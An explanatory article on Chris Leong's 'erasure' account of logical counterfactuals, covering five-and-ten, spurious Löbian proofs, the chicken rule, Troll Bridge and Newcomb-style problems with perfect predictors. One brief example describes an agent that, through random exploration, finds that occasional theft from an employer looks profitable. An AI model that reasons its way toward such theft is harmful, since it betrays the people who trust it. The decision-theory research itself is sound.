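# Chris Leong's Erasure Account of Logical Counterfactuals

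## What is a logical counterfactual, and why is it hard to define?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logical or mathematical fact were different, for example if 17 were divisible by 2 or if a fixed algorithm returned a different answer from the one it does return. Such claims matter in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, because an agent may be a computer program, and a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Chris Leong proposed an account of what these claims mean in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. On Leong's account, asking what would happen if an agent acted otherwise means dropping some of what one knows about the agent until more than one consistent story about it is left, and then comparing the stories. Leong calls this erasing, or forgetting,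 information. The post is an informal sketch and contains no proofs.

Leong's account addresses a problem that arises when a deterministic program must choose between two actions, a and b. The same input always produces the same output, and on its present input the program will return a. Returning b on that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling anything but 7336. Yet to choose well, the program has to compare what happens if it returns a with what happens if it returns b. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) asked how to construct an environment in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't actually do, and concluded that no existing theory answered this.

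Classical logic doesn't help define logical counterfactuals, because it treats an "if–then" statement as false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. When the "if" part is false, the statement is true whatever the "then" part says. This is one form of the principle of explosion, which says that anything follows from a contradiction. The forum post *My intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* gives the example of an exam on which the writer did not cheat. The statement "if I cheated, the universe has been destroyed" is then true in classical logic, but it gives no sensible person a reason to be honest.

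Soares and Fallenstein show the same problem in a decision procedure. In their example, a program always outputs "Low" in a game where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. A theorem-prover then tries to work out which output would have been best. It easily proves that the program does not output Medium, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3", and it may recommend Medium over High.

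Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. An agent usually works out what to expect from an action by conditioning on it, which means dividing by the probability that it takes that action. If the agent is certain it will take action a, it gives action b a probability of zero, so conditioning on b gives 0/0, which is undefined.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

This difficulty matters more when something besides the agent's own action depends on the agent's code, as in Newcomb's problem. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who was right in 99% of similar cases has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in B if and only if she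 predicted that the agent would take only B.

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares its options by what each act would cause, and holds everything else fixed. Its act cannot change what is already in box B. Call the probability that B is full p. Taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so such an agent typically finds B empty and gets only $1,000.

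Yudkowsky and Soares think this agent has imagined the wrong change. The agent's decision procedure computes a function f on an input x. The predictor works from a model of the agent, so her prediction also depends on f(x), much as the outputs of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, depend on the same sum. They say that two processes have subjunctive dependence when both involve the same calculation. This doesn't require a causal link, but correlation alone is not enough. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

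Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should suppose a different output for f(x) and let everything that subjunctively depends on f(x) change with it. If f(x) is "take only B", then B is 99% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If f(x) is "take both", then B is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the FDT agent takes only B.

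But f(x) has only one value. If the agent in fact takes one box, the $11,000 belongs to a scenario in which f(x) equals b even though f(x) equals a. Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to causal decision theory. Their equations should contain an operation that takes a false logical sentence and revises the agent's model of the world so that the sentence is true, but they did not know how to define one. They instead assumed that the agent starts with a map of which facts depend on which logical facts, and described how to draw that map as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

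They also thought the difficulty was technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people are fairly good at thinking about how their own choices bear on other people's predictions. The comparison with mathematicians seems limited, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent with its own source code may be able to prove what it will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), drew the opposite lesson from mathematics. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept every consequence they can derive, including contradictions. If FDT's supposition worked the same way, two-boxing would imply that the box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square.

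Schwarz wondered why the agent should suppose something impossible when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who picks b", which is an ordinary possibility. Alexander Kocurek makes a similar point in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). If "the agent's decision algorithm" can pick out different functions in different possible worlds, then supposing that it returns b is not supposing a contradiction. The impossibility returns only for an agent that is certain which function it computes and stays certain while making the supposition. Hardly any human is in that position, though a program that can read its own code might be.

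Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of this idea in which the agent asks "what if I used a different function?", and they thought it didn't remove the difficulty. The predictor models the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor making predictions as if that function behaved like the substitute. The variant was meant to avoid that supposition. Leong's proposal is of the same kind, so it has to answer this objection.

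### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can choose badly even when no predictor is involved. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the $5 bill because it knows its own code.

The setup has two short programs, each with access to the source code of both. The universe program pays 10 if the agent takes the 10 and 5 if the agent takes the 5. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x; if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This rule looks harmless because the payoffs set by the universe program are x = 5 and y = 10.

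Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5; if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof on which the 5 pays more than the 10. So it takes the 5.
3. That makes P true. The clause about the 5 holds because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The clause about the 10 holds because the agent does not take the 10, and an "if–then" statement with a false "if" is always true.
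4. So a proof of P would guarantee that P is true. The agent's proof system can go through this reasoning itself, since it has the code of both programs, and so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, now applies. In plain words: if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
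6. P therefore has a proof, with no supposing left over. The agent takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every step is valid. The agent turns down the 10 because it has proved that the 10 is worth nothing, and the proof works only because the agent turns down the 10. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent has this problem precisely when it has enough time to search for proofs.

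People also hold absurd beliefs of this kind, usually without harm. For example, someone who knows they will take the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does no damage because it concerns the worse option, whereas the program's belief concerns the option it should take.

The agent above is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only push it towards the 5. A fairer design looks for a provable payoff for each bill and takes the bill with the larger payoff. The result then depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out this dependence in *UDT with Known Search Order* for agents that use a proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT.

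Suppose that when the agent evaluates the 10, it looks first for a proof that taking it pays 0, and that the agent knows it searches in this order. If it could prove that it takes the 5, it could prove that it doesn't take the 10 and then, by explosion, that taking the 10 pays 0. It would find that proof before the proof that taking the 10 pays 10, compare 5 with 0, and take the 5. The agent can therefore prove that if there is a proof that it takes the 5, it takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it takes the 5, and so it does.

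Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in the bare version of the problem, because the honest proofs are very short, but it isn't safe in general. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* has a world program that pays 5 for one action and 10 for anything else. Adding a long, complicated computation to the branch that pays 10 lengthens the honest proof, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't have to involve that branch.

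### The chicken rule and random exploration

One standard repair, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, is the chicken rule. Before the agent looks for any payoffs, it checks each action for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action, which researchers call playing chicken with the universe. As long as the proof system proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding one would make it false. The agent then can't use explosion to derive false payoffs, so it finds the true ones and takes the $10. Agents in Benson-Tilsen's model more or less have to do this, because the only search order that guarantees the best result tries the highest conceivable payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as the rule.

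This fix is ugly because the agent stays ignorant of its own choice by threatening to falsify anything it proves about that choice. It can also fail, and *Troll Bridge* is the best-known example. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing a bridge is worth 1, unless a troll blows up the bridge, which makes crossing worth 0. When the agent reasons by proof, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's proof system is inconsistent.

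Suppose the agent could prove that crossing ends in an explosion. It would then cross only if the chicken rule forced it to, which happens when it has also proved that it won't cross. A system that proves the agent won't cross, and can check that the agent does, is inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. The claim that crossing ends in an explosion would therefore be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so the agent doesn't cross, even though the bridge was safe.

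The other fix is to let the agent learn from experience through random exploration, or epsilon-exploration, which makes it take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. Over many rounds of five-and-ten, it would sometimes take the $10 and learn what it was worth. Uncertainty about its own hardware is not enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects that a damaged agent going right would do badly.

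The agent learns this way what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a one-off random theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so theft looks profitable whenever the agent tries it as an experiment. But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

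Leong starts with a more basic question than either repair does. Before asking how an agent should compute the consequences of f(x) = b, he asks what it could mean to suppose that f(x) = b when f(x) = a. He answers that the supposition stands in for a different, well-defined question about agents that could consistently exist, and he applies this answer to both five-and-ten and a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He also describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten something without actually forgetting it.

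## How does erasing information create alternatives to choose between?

### Raw and decision counterfactuals

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defected might wonder what would have happened if she had cooperated. Leong thinks her question could mean two things.

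The question of what would happen if a player who defects had cooperated could be about a raw counterfactual, which is an alternative model of the world that contains no contradictions. Leong makes one by replacing or altering parts of a causal model, a description of what influences what. In the resulting model, the player is a cooperative person with a past that would make her one. The question could also be about a decision counterfactual, which changes only the action. The player is still the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when she "magically" cooperates. Leong calls this model inconsistent because her action doesn't fit the kind of person she is.

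He still thinks decision counterfactuals are useful, because they approximate raw ones. Altering a model all the way back in time takes a lot of work, and nobody has the data to do it for practical decisions. In textbook problems, it is usually easy to imagine a raw counterfactual that fits the story and gives the same answer. For example, if the player faces a stranger who knows nothing about her, the stranger's move is the same whether she was always a cooperator or became one a second ago, so changing only the last moment gives the right payoffs.

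The approximation fails when making the action fit the past would also change something that affects the payoff. If the other player is an exact copy of her, the copy also cooperates in any history where she cooperates, and changing only her action at the last moment leaves this out. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, a different choice requires a different past self, and the predictor studied that past self, so the contents of box B also differ. Leong thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to suppose they can change the decision and keep the prediction. He suggests saying "shift counterfactuals" instead of "change a decision". The agent is then comparing two whole histories, each with its own prediction, so nothing has to affect the past.

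Functional decision theory comes closer to what Leong wants because it removes most of the mismatch between the agent and its surroundings. But it still assumes that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a, and Leong wants a foundation without that assumption.

### Why a full description leaves nothing to choose

The raw counterfactuals available to a person depend on what that person knows. Leong illustrates this with a game from an earlier post. Two people each choose A or B. A predictor can tell each player either that the other will choose A or that the other will choose the same as they do, and it knows that each will choose A in either case. A player who hears that the other will choose A has two histories to consider, one in which both choose A and one in which only she chooses B, so the other's choice stays fixed. A player who hears that the other will choose the same as she does also has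 two histories to consider, but in these both choose A or both choose B, so the two choices change together. If the predictor tells one player the first fact and the other player the second, only one of them will see their choices as linked, though both have been told the truth about the same game. Leong concluded that logical counterfactuals are more about a person's knowledge of the world than about the world itself.

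When several raw counterfactuals fit what someone knows, they can pick the best one without erasing any information. For example, the ordinary Newcomb's problem allows for agents that take only box B and agents that take both boxes, and an onlooker can see that those that take only B end up richer.

If a description covers the agent and its environment "down to the atom", only one action is consistent with it, which leaves no alternatives to choose between. Much less information can have the same effect. Anyone who knows the payoffs, and knows that the agent maximizes utility (a measure of how much it values an outcome), can work out what it will do unless two options tie. Leong says that "what should the agent do?" then has a trivial answer, which is the only thing it can do. He sets aside cases in which one can't prove the action from the description.

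Whether a problem is trivial in this way also depends on who is judging the decision. In an external problem, an observer outside the situation, with unlimited time to think, judges the agents inside it. The observer asks "What decision maximises utility?" and can consider any agent, including ones that don't care about utility. In a reflective problem, the agent judges its own decision and knows its own source code. If it is a utility maximizer, it has to ask which decision maximizes utility *for a utility maximizer*, which usually leaves only one decision. The agent then uses "I maximize utility" both as its standard for comparing actions and as evidence about which action it will take.

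Leong works mostly on external problems, in which a theorist analyzes an agent from the outside. The agent can still be part of its environment, like a program running inside a simulated world, so he thinks theorists can make surprising progress this way.

### The erasure procedure

If only one action fits the description, Leong proposes describing less. Put in order, his method has four steps.

1. Start with a causal model that identifies the agent and the things that depend on it.
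2. Remove the facts that fix the agent's action, along with any other facts that entail them.
3. List the agents that are consistent with what remains, and let the environment respond to each of them.
4. Compare how these agents fare, and endorse the action of the one that does best.

The second half of step 2 is needed because deleting "the agent takes the $10" achieves nothing if the model still contains "the agent always takes the most money" and "$10 is more than $5", which together imply the deleted fact.

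In the notation of functional decision theory, the procedure replaces the agent's function f with a function f′ that resembles f but returns b on the input x. It makes this replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares objected to imagining a different function because they worried that the predictor would still be modeling the old one. Leong can answer that in a raw counterfactual the predictor models f′, and predicts it correctly, because f′ replaces f throughout the history.

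To replace f, someone has to know where it occurs, and that is close to the map of logical dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know how to draw. Leong replies that theorists needn't build this map from the atoms up. They can start with a causal model in which someone has already identified the agent, and add an account of what to forget. This makes the job easier, though partly by assuming that a good causal model is available. Leong also says that f′ must be similar to f in certain ways, which he has not yet specified. In a simple problem, it hardly matters what these similarities are, because every agent that takes the same action gets the same payoff.

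Leong contrasts this with what he calls the paraconsistent approach, which keeps f, supposes that f(x) = b anyway, and blocks the bad inferences that would follow. His main example is the chicken rule. He admits the name is loose, since these methods don't use paraconsistent logic, a family of logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. He grants that the approach is easier to use informally and that proof-based versions of functional decision theory handle reflective problems very well. He wants to keep these methods and use raw counterfactuals to explain why their answers are right when they are right.

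### The five-and-ten problem without self-knowledge

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives the simplest version of the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent reasons in ordinary language. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always goes for the most money, so if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and therefore it should take the $5. The entry also gives a version in which the agent is certain that it will never take the $5. By the principle of explosion, taking the $5 then implies any payoff, including an enormous one, so the agent takes the $5 to get it.

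Both arguments need a premise about the agent. In one it is "I always go for the most money", and in the other it is "I will never take the $5". Leong's solution removes such premises. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it follows some strategy of the form "take the $5 with probability p, and the $10 with probability 1 − p". Every value of p from 0 to 1 describes an agent that could exist, and the rules of the game give each of them an expected payoff:

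5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when p = 0, so the agent should always take the $10. Leong sees no downside to the forgetting, because the agent doesn't need to know that it is a utility maximizer in order to do this sum. (In a problem with further choices to come, it might need to know, since that would tell it what it will do later.)

Leong adds that erasure solves the problem without random exploration. An agent that takes the $10 but switches to the other bill 1% of the time has p = 0.01 and an expected payoff of $9.95. It gives up an average of five cents a round to keep both actions possible. An agent that erases information can consider both actions without ever taking the worse one.

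Erasure supplies the agent's options but not their values. The 10 in the formula comes from the universe program, the part of the model that Leong kept. Suppose the agent's model wrongly represents the $10 bill as a worthless forgery. The expected payoff becomes 5p, the best strategy is p = 1, and the agent takes the $5 every time and never discovers its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general danger with bad counterfactuals: an agent that wrongly rates an action as poor won't take it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the rating. Random exploration can provide that feedback. The exploring agent gives up five cents a round for information about payoffs that Leong's agent has by assumption, so the comparison between $10 and $9.95 is fair only when the agent already knows what the bills are worth.

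Within those limits, the solution works. Both bad arguments, like the spurious proof, draw a false conclusion about money from a fact about the agent. An agent cannot make that inference if it reads the payoffs from the universe program and leaves its own code out of the calculation.

### Demski's and Taylor's replies

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, described a different problem in the comments on Leong's post. In Leong's version, as Demski understood it, a theorist receives a complete description of a universe that already contains the agent. The agent does whatever its code makes it do, and the theorist has to judge whether it did well. In Demski's version, the theorist receives a universe with two bills on the table and no agent, a "world with a hole in it", and has to write the agent that goes in the hole. Whatever code the theorist writes, the agent must know that code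 and be able to reason about it. The theorist therefore still has something to decide, but the agent faces a fully specified universe. The agent must also reach the $10 by reasoning that would carry over to other problems, which rules out a program that just says "take the $10".

Leong accepted this description of his version, except that he was also interested in the reflective problem and thought the external one was easier to understand first. He distinguished a complete description of a world, a decision problem as an outside observer sees it, and the same problem as the agent sees it. He was working on how to get from the complete description to the observer's problem, and Demski on how to get from there to the agent's. Leong thought that anyone who skipped his part would assume an answer to it without noticing. Demski agreed that they mostly differed over what to study first, but he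 remained uneasy because a theorist is also part of the world and may never have a complete description of it. A theory that starts from one may therefore rest on assumptions that have to be dropped later.

Demski's version is the harder test, and Leong's solution only partly passes it. One could write an agent that calculates 10 − 5p from the universe program without consulting its own code. It would take the $10 even if it knew its own code. But the theorist, not the agent, would have worked out which knowledge to ignore. For five-and-ten, then, erasure gives a way to evaluate whatever fills the hole and a design for an agent that handles this one problem.

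Leong later came to think that five-and-ten was a rather narrow problem. In a 2022 discussion with the researcher Jessica Taylor, he argued that it arises because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals so that they can reuse proof systems. He expected almost any other formal system to avoid it. Taylor replied that an agent following evidential decision theory, which values actions by conditioning on them, has no defined expected value for the $10 if it is completely certain it will take the $5. This is the 0/0 problem again, and it doesn't involve proofs or Löb's theorem. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realized, though he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

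Taylor's example is awkward for Leong's diagnosis but not for his remedy. Erasure removes facts such as the agent's certainty that it will take the $5. The formula 10 − 5p also never divides by the probability of an action. It compares agents that take the $5 with agents that take the $10, so no agent has to evaluate an action it is certain not to take.

Taylor also pointed out that causal decision theory gets five-and-ten right by imagining something physically impossible. A decision counterfactual is good enough here because nothing in the problem depends on the agent's past, so five-and-ten gives no reason to prefer raw counterfactuals. Taylor did offer a case that might. In it, a demon looks for violations of the laws of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. It never finds any, so it shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But a causal decision theorist who imagines acting otherwise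 at the last moment is imagining a violation, and with it the end of the universe. In a raw counterfactual, the agent was different all along, so no law is broken and the demon doesn't destroy the universe.

### What an agent can safely forget

An agent that follows the chicken rule never proves which bill it will leave on the table, so as far as its proofs go, it might take either. An agent that has erased the facts about its choice is in the same position, which fits Leong's claim that the rule only imitates forgetting. Demski observed that five-and-ten needn't look like a problem about impossible actions to an agent in this position. Leong answered that the agent is still reasoning about inconsistent actions "beneath the surface", and that theorists need a way to tell whether it is doing so correctly, especially in edge cases such as Troll Bridge.

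In that case, the imitation could differ from the real thing. The chicken-rule agent refuses to cross a safe bridge. An observer using erasure could compare an agent that crosses with one that stays, give both a consistent proof system, and find that crossing yields 1 and staying yields 0.5. But this comparison assumes that the agent that crosses keeps its consistent proof system, and whether it may do so depends on the similarities between f and f′, which Leong did not specify.

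*Logical Counterfactuals are Low Res*, an earlier post by the forum user shminux that Leong cites, makes a related argument. From high up, a road looks like a single lane, and a car that turned right seems as if it could have turned left. Seen from closer, the road has many lanes, and the car was in one that only goes right. For shminux, asking what else a deterministic agent could have done means asking what small difference in its algorithm or inputs would have led to a different output. Worlds with such differences are possible, so they need no special theory.

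Leong agrees with shminux that the alternatives are slightly different agents. But he thinks shminux merely blurs the model with noise, while erasure drops particular facts, of a kind that "doesn't affect the outcome". "Noise" seems a little unfair to shminux, who wanted people to look more closely at the agent, but the two approaches do differ. The smallest change that makes a program take the other bill might be a hardware fault, and a faulty agent may do badly for reasons unrelated to the bill. Leong wants to keep whatever matters for the payoff and drop the rest. His wording needs some care, since the agent's action does affect the outcome. He can safely drop information such as whether the agent is a utility maximizer, which affects the payoff in five-and-ten only through the bill the agent takes.

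Leong first guesses that erasure works on what he calls fair problems, in which the reward depends only on what the agent outputs or what others predict it will output. These are the problems on which functional decision theory is meant to do best. An unfair problem might reward an "alphabetical decision theorist", who always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punish every other type of agent. An agent that picked the same option for a better reason would still be punished. In this problem, erasing information about how the agent chooses would erase what determines its payoff.

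He then argues that this definition is too strict. Suppose a program's reward depends both on whether it outputs A or B and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. Say the reward is 1 for a short run that outputs A, 4 for a short run that outputs B, 2 for a long run that outputs A and 3 for a long run that outputs B. The theorist then has to keep running time in the model and compare four kinds of agent instead of two. Leong would still call the problem fair, at least roughly, if some program can work out all four rewards quickly and then either answer at once or keep running for a while first. With these rewards it would stop at once and output B, and with different rewards it could still get the highest one.

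If no program can analyze the options in a short time, the problem is fair only when the best option is to run for a long time. An AI that must handle many different problems also needs more code, which slows it down, and it may spend time checking its calculations or philosophical assumptions before committing. Leong therefore suggests treating fairness as a matter of degree, measured by how much extra thinking a program can do and still be able to count as short.

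## What happens when the predictor is never wrong?

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, a person can take both boxes and still find the million. A perfect predictor rules this out. That changes little in the ordinary version of the problem, where one-boxers (agents that take only box B) get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. It causes trouble when an agent learns something about the prediction before acting, because some agents then can't consistently be in the situation described in the problem.

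### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The best-known case is Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveler is dying in the desert, and a passing driver offers a lift for money that the traveler can pay only in town. The Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry that Leong created, sets the price at $100. The driver predicts whether the traveler will pay, and gives lifts only to people who will. Once in town, the traveler no longer needs the driver and could save money by not paying. But the driver would have left anyone who would do that behind in the desert.

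In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), Leong noted that LessWrong users broadly agree that the traveler should pay, although the problem is surprisingly hard to define when the driver's predictions are never wrong. Showing that paying is better requires comparing payers with people who never pay, so the driver has to predict what a non-payer would do in town. But a driver who predicts perfectly never takes a non-payer to town. "A non-payer is in town" therefore contradicts the rules of the problem, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the non-payer pays.

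A tiny error rate removes the contradiction. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everyone if the number is 1, and predicts perfectly otherwise. Even if the driver draws 120, we can easily imagine a 1 instead, in which case a non-payer can be in town. Leong considered treating perfect predictors as if they had a small chance of error, but he was not satisfied with this because an agent might reasonably act differently against a perfect predictor than against a nearly perfect one.

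He also considered a driver who predicts only whether the traveler's presence in town would be logically coherent. But he couldn't say what it would mean, concretely, for a person's presence in town to be incoherent. Committing to refuse payment in an impossible situation doesn't seem to bind anyone to anything. And since everything is true in a contradictory situation, all such situations look the same.

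### Predicting the response to an input

In Leong's solution, the driver predicts how the traveler would respond to the information that a person in town would receive, rather than what the traveler would do in town. A non-payer is never in town, but their decision algorithm still returns an answer if given the input "you are in town".

The formal version begins with what Leong calls "world models with holes". Each is a list of facts about the world that leaves out how the agent decides. The hitchhiker problem has three:

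1. The traveler is in the desert at the start, with a utility of 0.
2. The traveler is in town, because the driver predicted payment. Paying subtracts 50 from the traveler's utility, and whether the traveler pays is left blank.
3. The traveler is still in the desert, because the driver predicted no payment. The traveler's utility is −1,000,000.

Each model has a matching sequence of observations. In the second model, the traveler observes the desert and then the town. Leong also counts the rules of the problem as observations, as if an oracle had told them to the agent. The input therefore includes the fact that the driver predicts perfectly, and an agent can respond to that fact, which it can't do when the problem is changed so that the driver has a small error rate.

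A "fact-derivation algorithm", the same for every agent, then takes a sequence of observations and returns the number of the model it represents. The agent's decision algorithm receives only this number and returns an action. The second model is contradictory for a non-payer, who could derive anything from it, so Leong uses the number 2 instead, which involves no contradiction. Payers can reach town without contradiction, so their observations determine what the number stands for. Leong then gives the same observations to agents that could never make them.

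To predict a non-payer, the driver takes the observations a payer would make in town, converts them to the number 2, and gives that number to the non-payer's algorithm. The algorithm returns "don't pay", so the driver leaves, and the non-payer ends with −1,000,000. An agent that always pays returns "pay", gets the lift and ends with −50. Paying is better by 999,950, and the calculation never puts a non-payer in town.

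A non-payer that received the town input would conclude that its situation was impossible. Leong pointed out that the agent's model of the world could be wrong, so a commitment about how to respond to this input is still meaningful. One complication is that two sequences of observations might lead to the same model. For example, a traveler might pay after arriving by the north road but not after arriving by the south road. The driver's prediction would then depend on which sequence the driver used, so Leong would add such details to the model.

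Asking about inputs is most natural when the agent is a program. The Alignment Forum entry suggests imagining a predictor that has the agent's source code and knows what input it will receive. A hardware fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but the predictor is close enough to perfect for the abstraction to be useful.

Leong later added a note to the post saying that updateless decision theory (UDT) already does something very similar. A UDT agent chooses a policy in advance, which is a map from every input it might receive to an action. The map has an entry for the town input even if the agent can never be in town, and a predictor can consult that entry. Leong says his post mainly explored a part of UDT that people seldom examine in detail. One difference is that UDT associates inputs with probabilities over the ways events might unfold, while Leong's algorithm associates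 inputs with definite models, and only for situations that some agent could consistently be in.

The method is less useful for logical counterfactuals about mathematics. Leong suggested extending it to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", but admitted that it gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general. One can ask without contradiction how an agent would respond to being told that the digit is even, but the answer describes only the agent's response, not what else would be true if the digit were even.

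### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb's Problem, one box holds $1,000, and the agent can see whether a second box holds $1,000,000. A perfect predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. The agent sees the million and has to decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

Schwarz thinks it should. He treats the problem as one of several in which rational people end up worse off than irrational ones, since taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. The argument has less force when the predictor is perfect, because the rules then exclude leaving with $1,001,000, the only outcome that includes the extra $1,000.

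Taken literally, the rules leave the agent nothing to decide. If the agent sees the million, the predictor predicted one-boxing, and since the predictor is never wrong, the agent will one-box. Leong makes this a decision problem again by erasing the agent's choice from the description. He must also erase the fact that the agent sees a full box, because that fact and the rules together entail the choice. The remaining description is consistent with two kinds of agent. One-boxers see the million and receive it, while two-boxers see an empty box and receive $1,000. Leong endorses one-boxing because one-boxers receive more.

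This comparison also changes the question from how an agent looking at a million dollars does to how agents compare at the end of the problem, whatever they saw. Leong still needs the method of inputs, because the predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, and a two-boxer never sees it.

Dividing agents into one-boxers and two-boxers is a little too coarse, because the predictor considers only the response to a full box. In a later exchange with a commenter, Leong discussed an agent that always does the opposite of what the predictor seems to expect. It would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it finds the box empty, and then it takes only the empty box. There are four possible policies:

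| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty box | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |

The contrary agent one-boxes and gets nothing, so the final action alone doesn't determine the payoff. The advice to take one box on seeing the million still holds, since both of the best policies do that.

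### When later choices affect the payoff

Leong himself considers policies because of a harder version of the problem. In this version, the agent gets a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000 if it one-boxes, or between $0 and $10 million if it two-boxes.

If the theorist erases everything about how the agent decides, the remaining one-boxers include some that later take $1,000 and some that later take $2,000. They end with $1,001,000 and $1,002,000 respectively, so one-boxing has no single payoff. Two-boxers end with either $1,000 or $10,001,000.

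Averaging these totals wouldn't reliably fix the problem. Suppose the larger offer to two-boxers were $1.5 million instead of $10 million. Two-boxers would average $751,000 and one-boxers $1,001,500, which favors one-boxing. Yet an agent that two-boxed and then took the $1.5 million would leave with $1,501,000, more than any one-boxer.

The theorist could let the agent remember that it maximizes utility, so that it knows it will take the larger sum later. But that knowledge, combined with the payoffs, also fixes its first choice, and only one kind of agent remains. Leong's solution is to "collapse" the three decisions into one choice of policy. A policy states whether to one-box, what to take after one-boxing and what to take after two-boxing, so there are eight policies, each with a definite total. The best one-boxing policies yield $1,002,000. The best two-boxing policies yield $10,001,000,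 so the agent should two-box and then take the $10 million. The theorist can now safely erase the fact that the agent maximizes utility, because the policy already specifies what it will do later.

### Seen, or simulated as seen

Leong had always doubted one step of this approach. The problem is to decide what an agent should do on seeing a million dollars, but the solver begins by forgetting that the agent saw it. He revised this step in November 2019 in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*.

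Leong observed that three assumptions can't all hold for a two-boxer: that the agent sees the million, that the million is there only if the predictor expects one-boxing in this situation, and that the predictor is perfect. He thought people usually relax the first, replacing "the agent sees a full box" with "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates the agent seeing one". A two-boxer who actually sees an empty box can satisfy this weaker assumption.

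This is still erasure in one sense, because the rules already implied that the predictor simulates the agent, so adding "or simulated" removes nearly all the content of the assumption. But Leong found it easier to argue that the problem stayed the same after weakening the assumption than after deleting it. He concluded that talking about erasure could be "incredibly misleading", and that theorists should ask which assumption to "erase or relax". He also said that this choice rests on social convention, because mathematics can't prove what an ambiguous problem means.

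One commenter replied that two-boxing had never been inconsistent, because the predictor can simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what it does. The commenter wrote a short Haskell program to demonstrate this. Leong called the program "kind of cool" but said it missed the point. A valid proof can still have a false premise, Leong argued, so anyone who formalizes an informal problem also has to justify the formalization. The program had replaced the usual "you see a full box" with "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". Leong agreed with the replacement but wanted an argument for it. The commenter then said the two of them didn't disagree, since Leong was trying to justify what people already did, and Leong said the exchange had prompted him to edit the post.

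Leong seems right about this, though the program shows that little is left to do once someone has chosen the relaxed reading. The predictor runs the agent on one input and the agent acts on another, so no contradiction arises.

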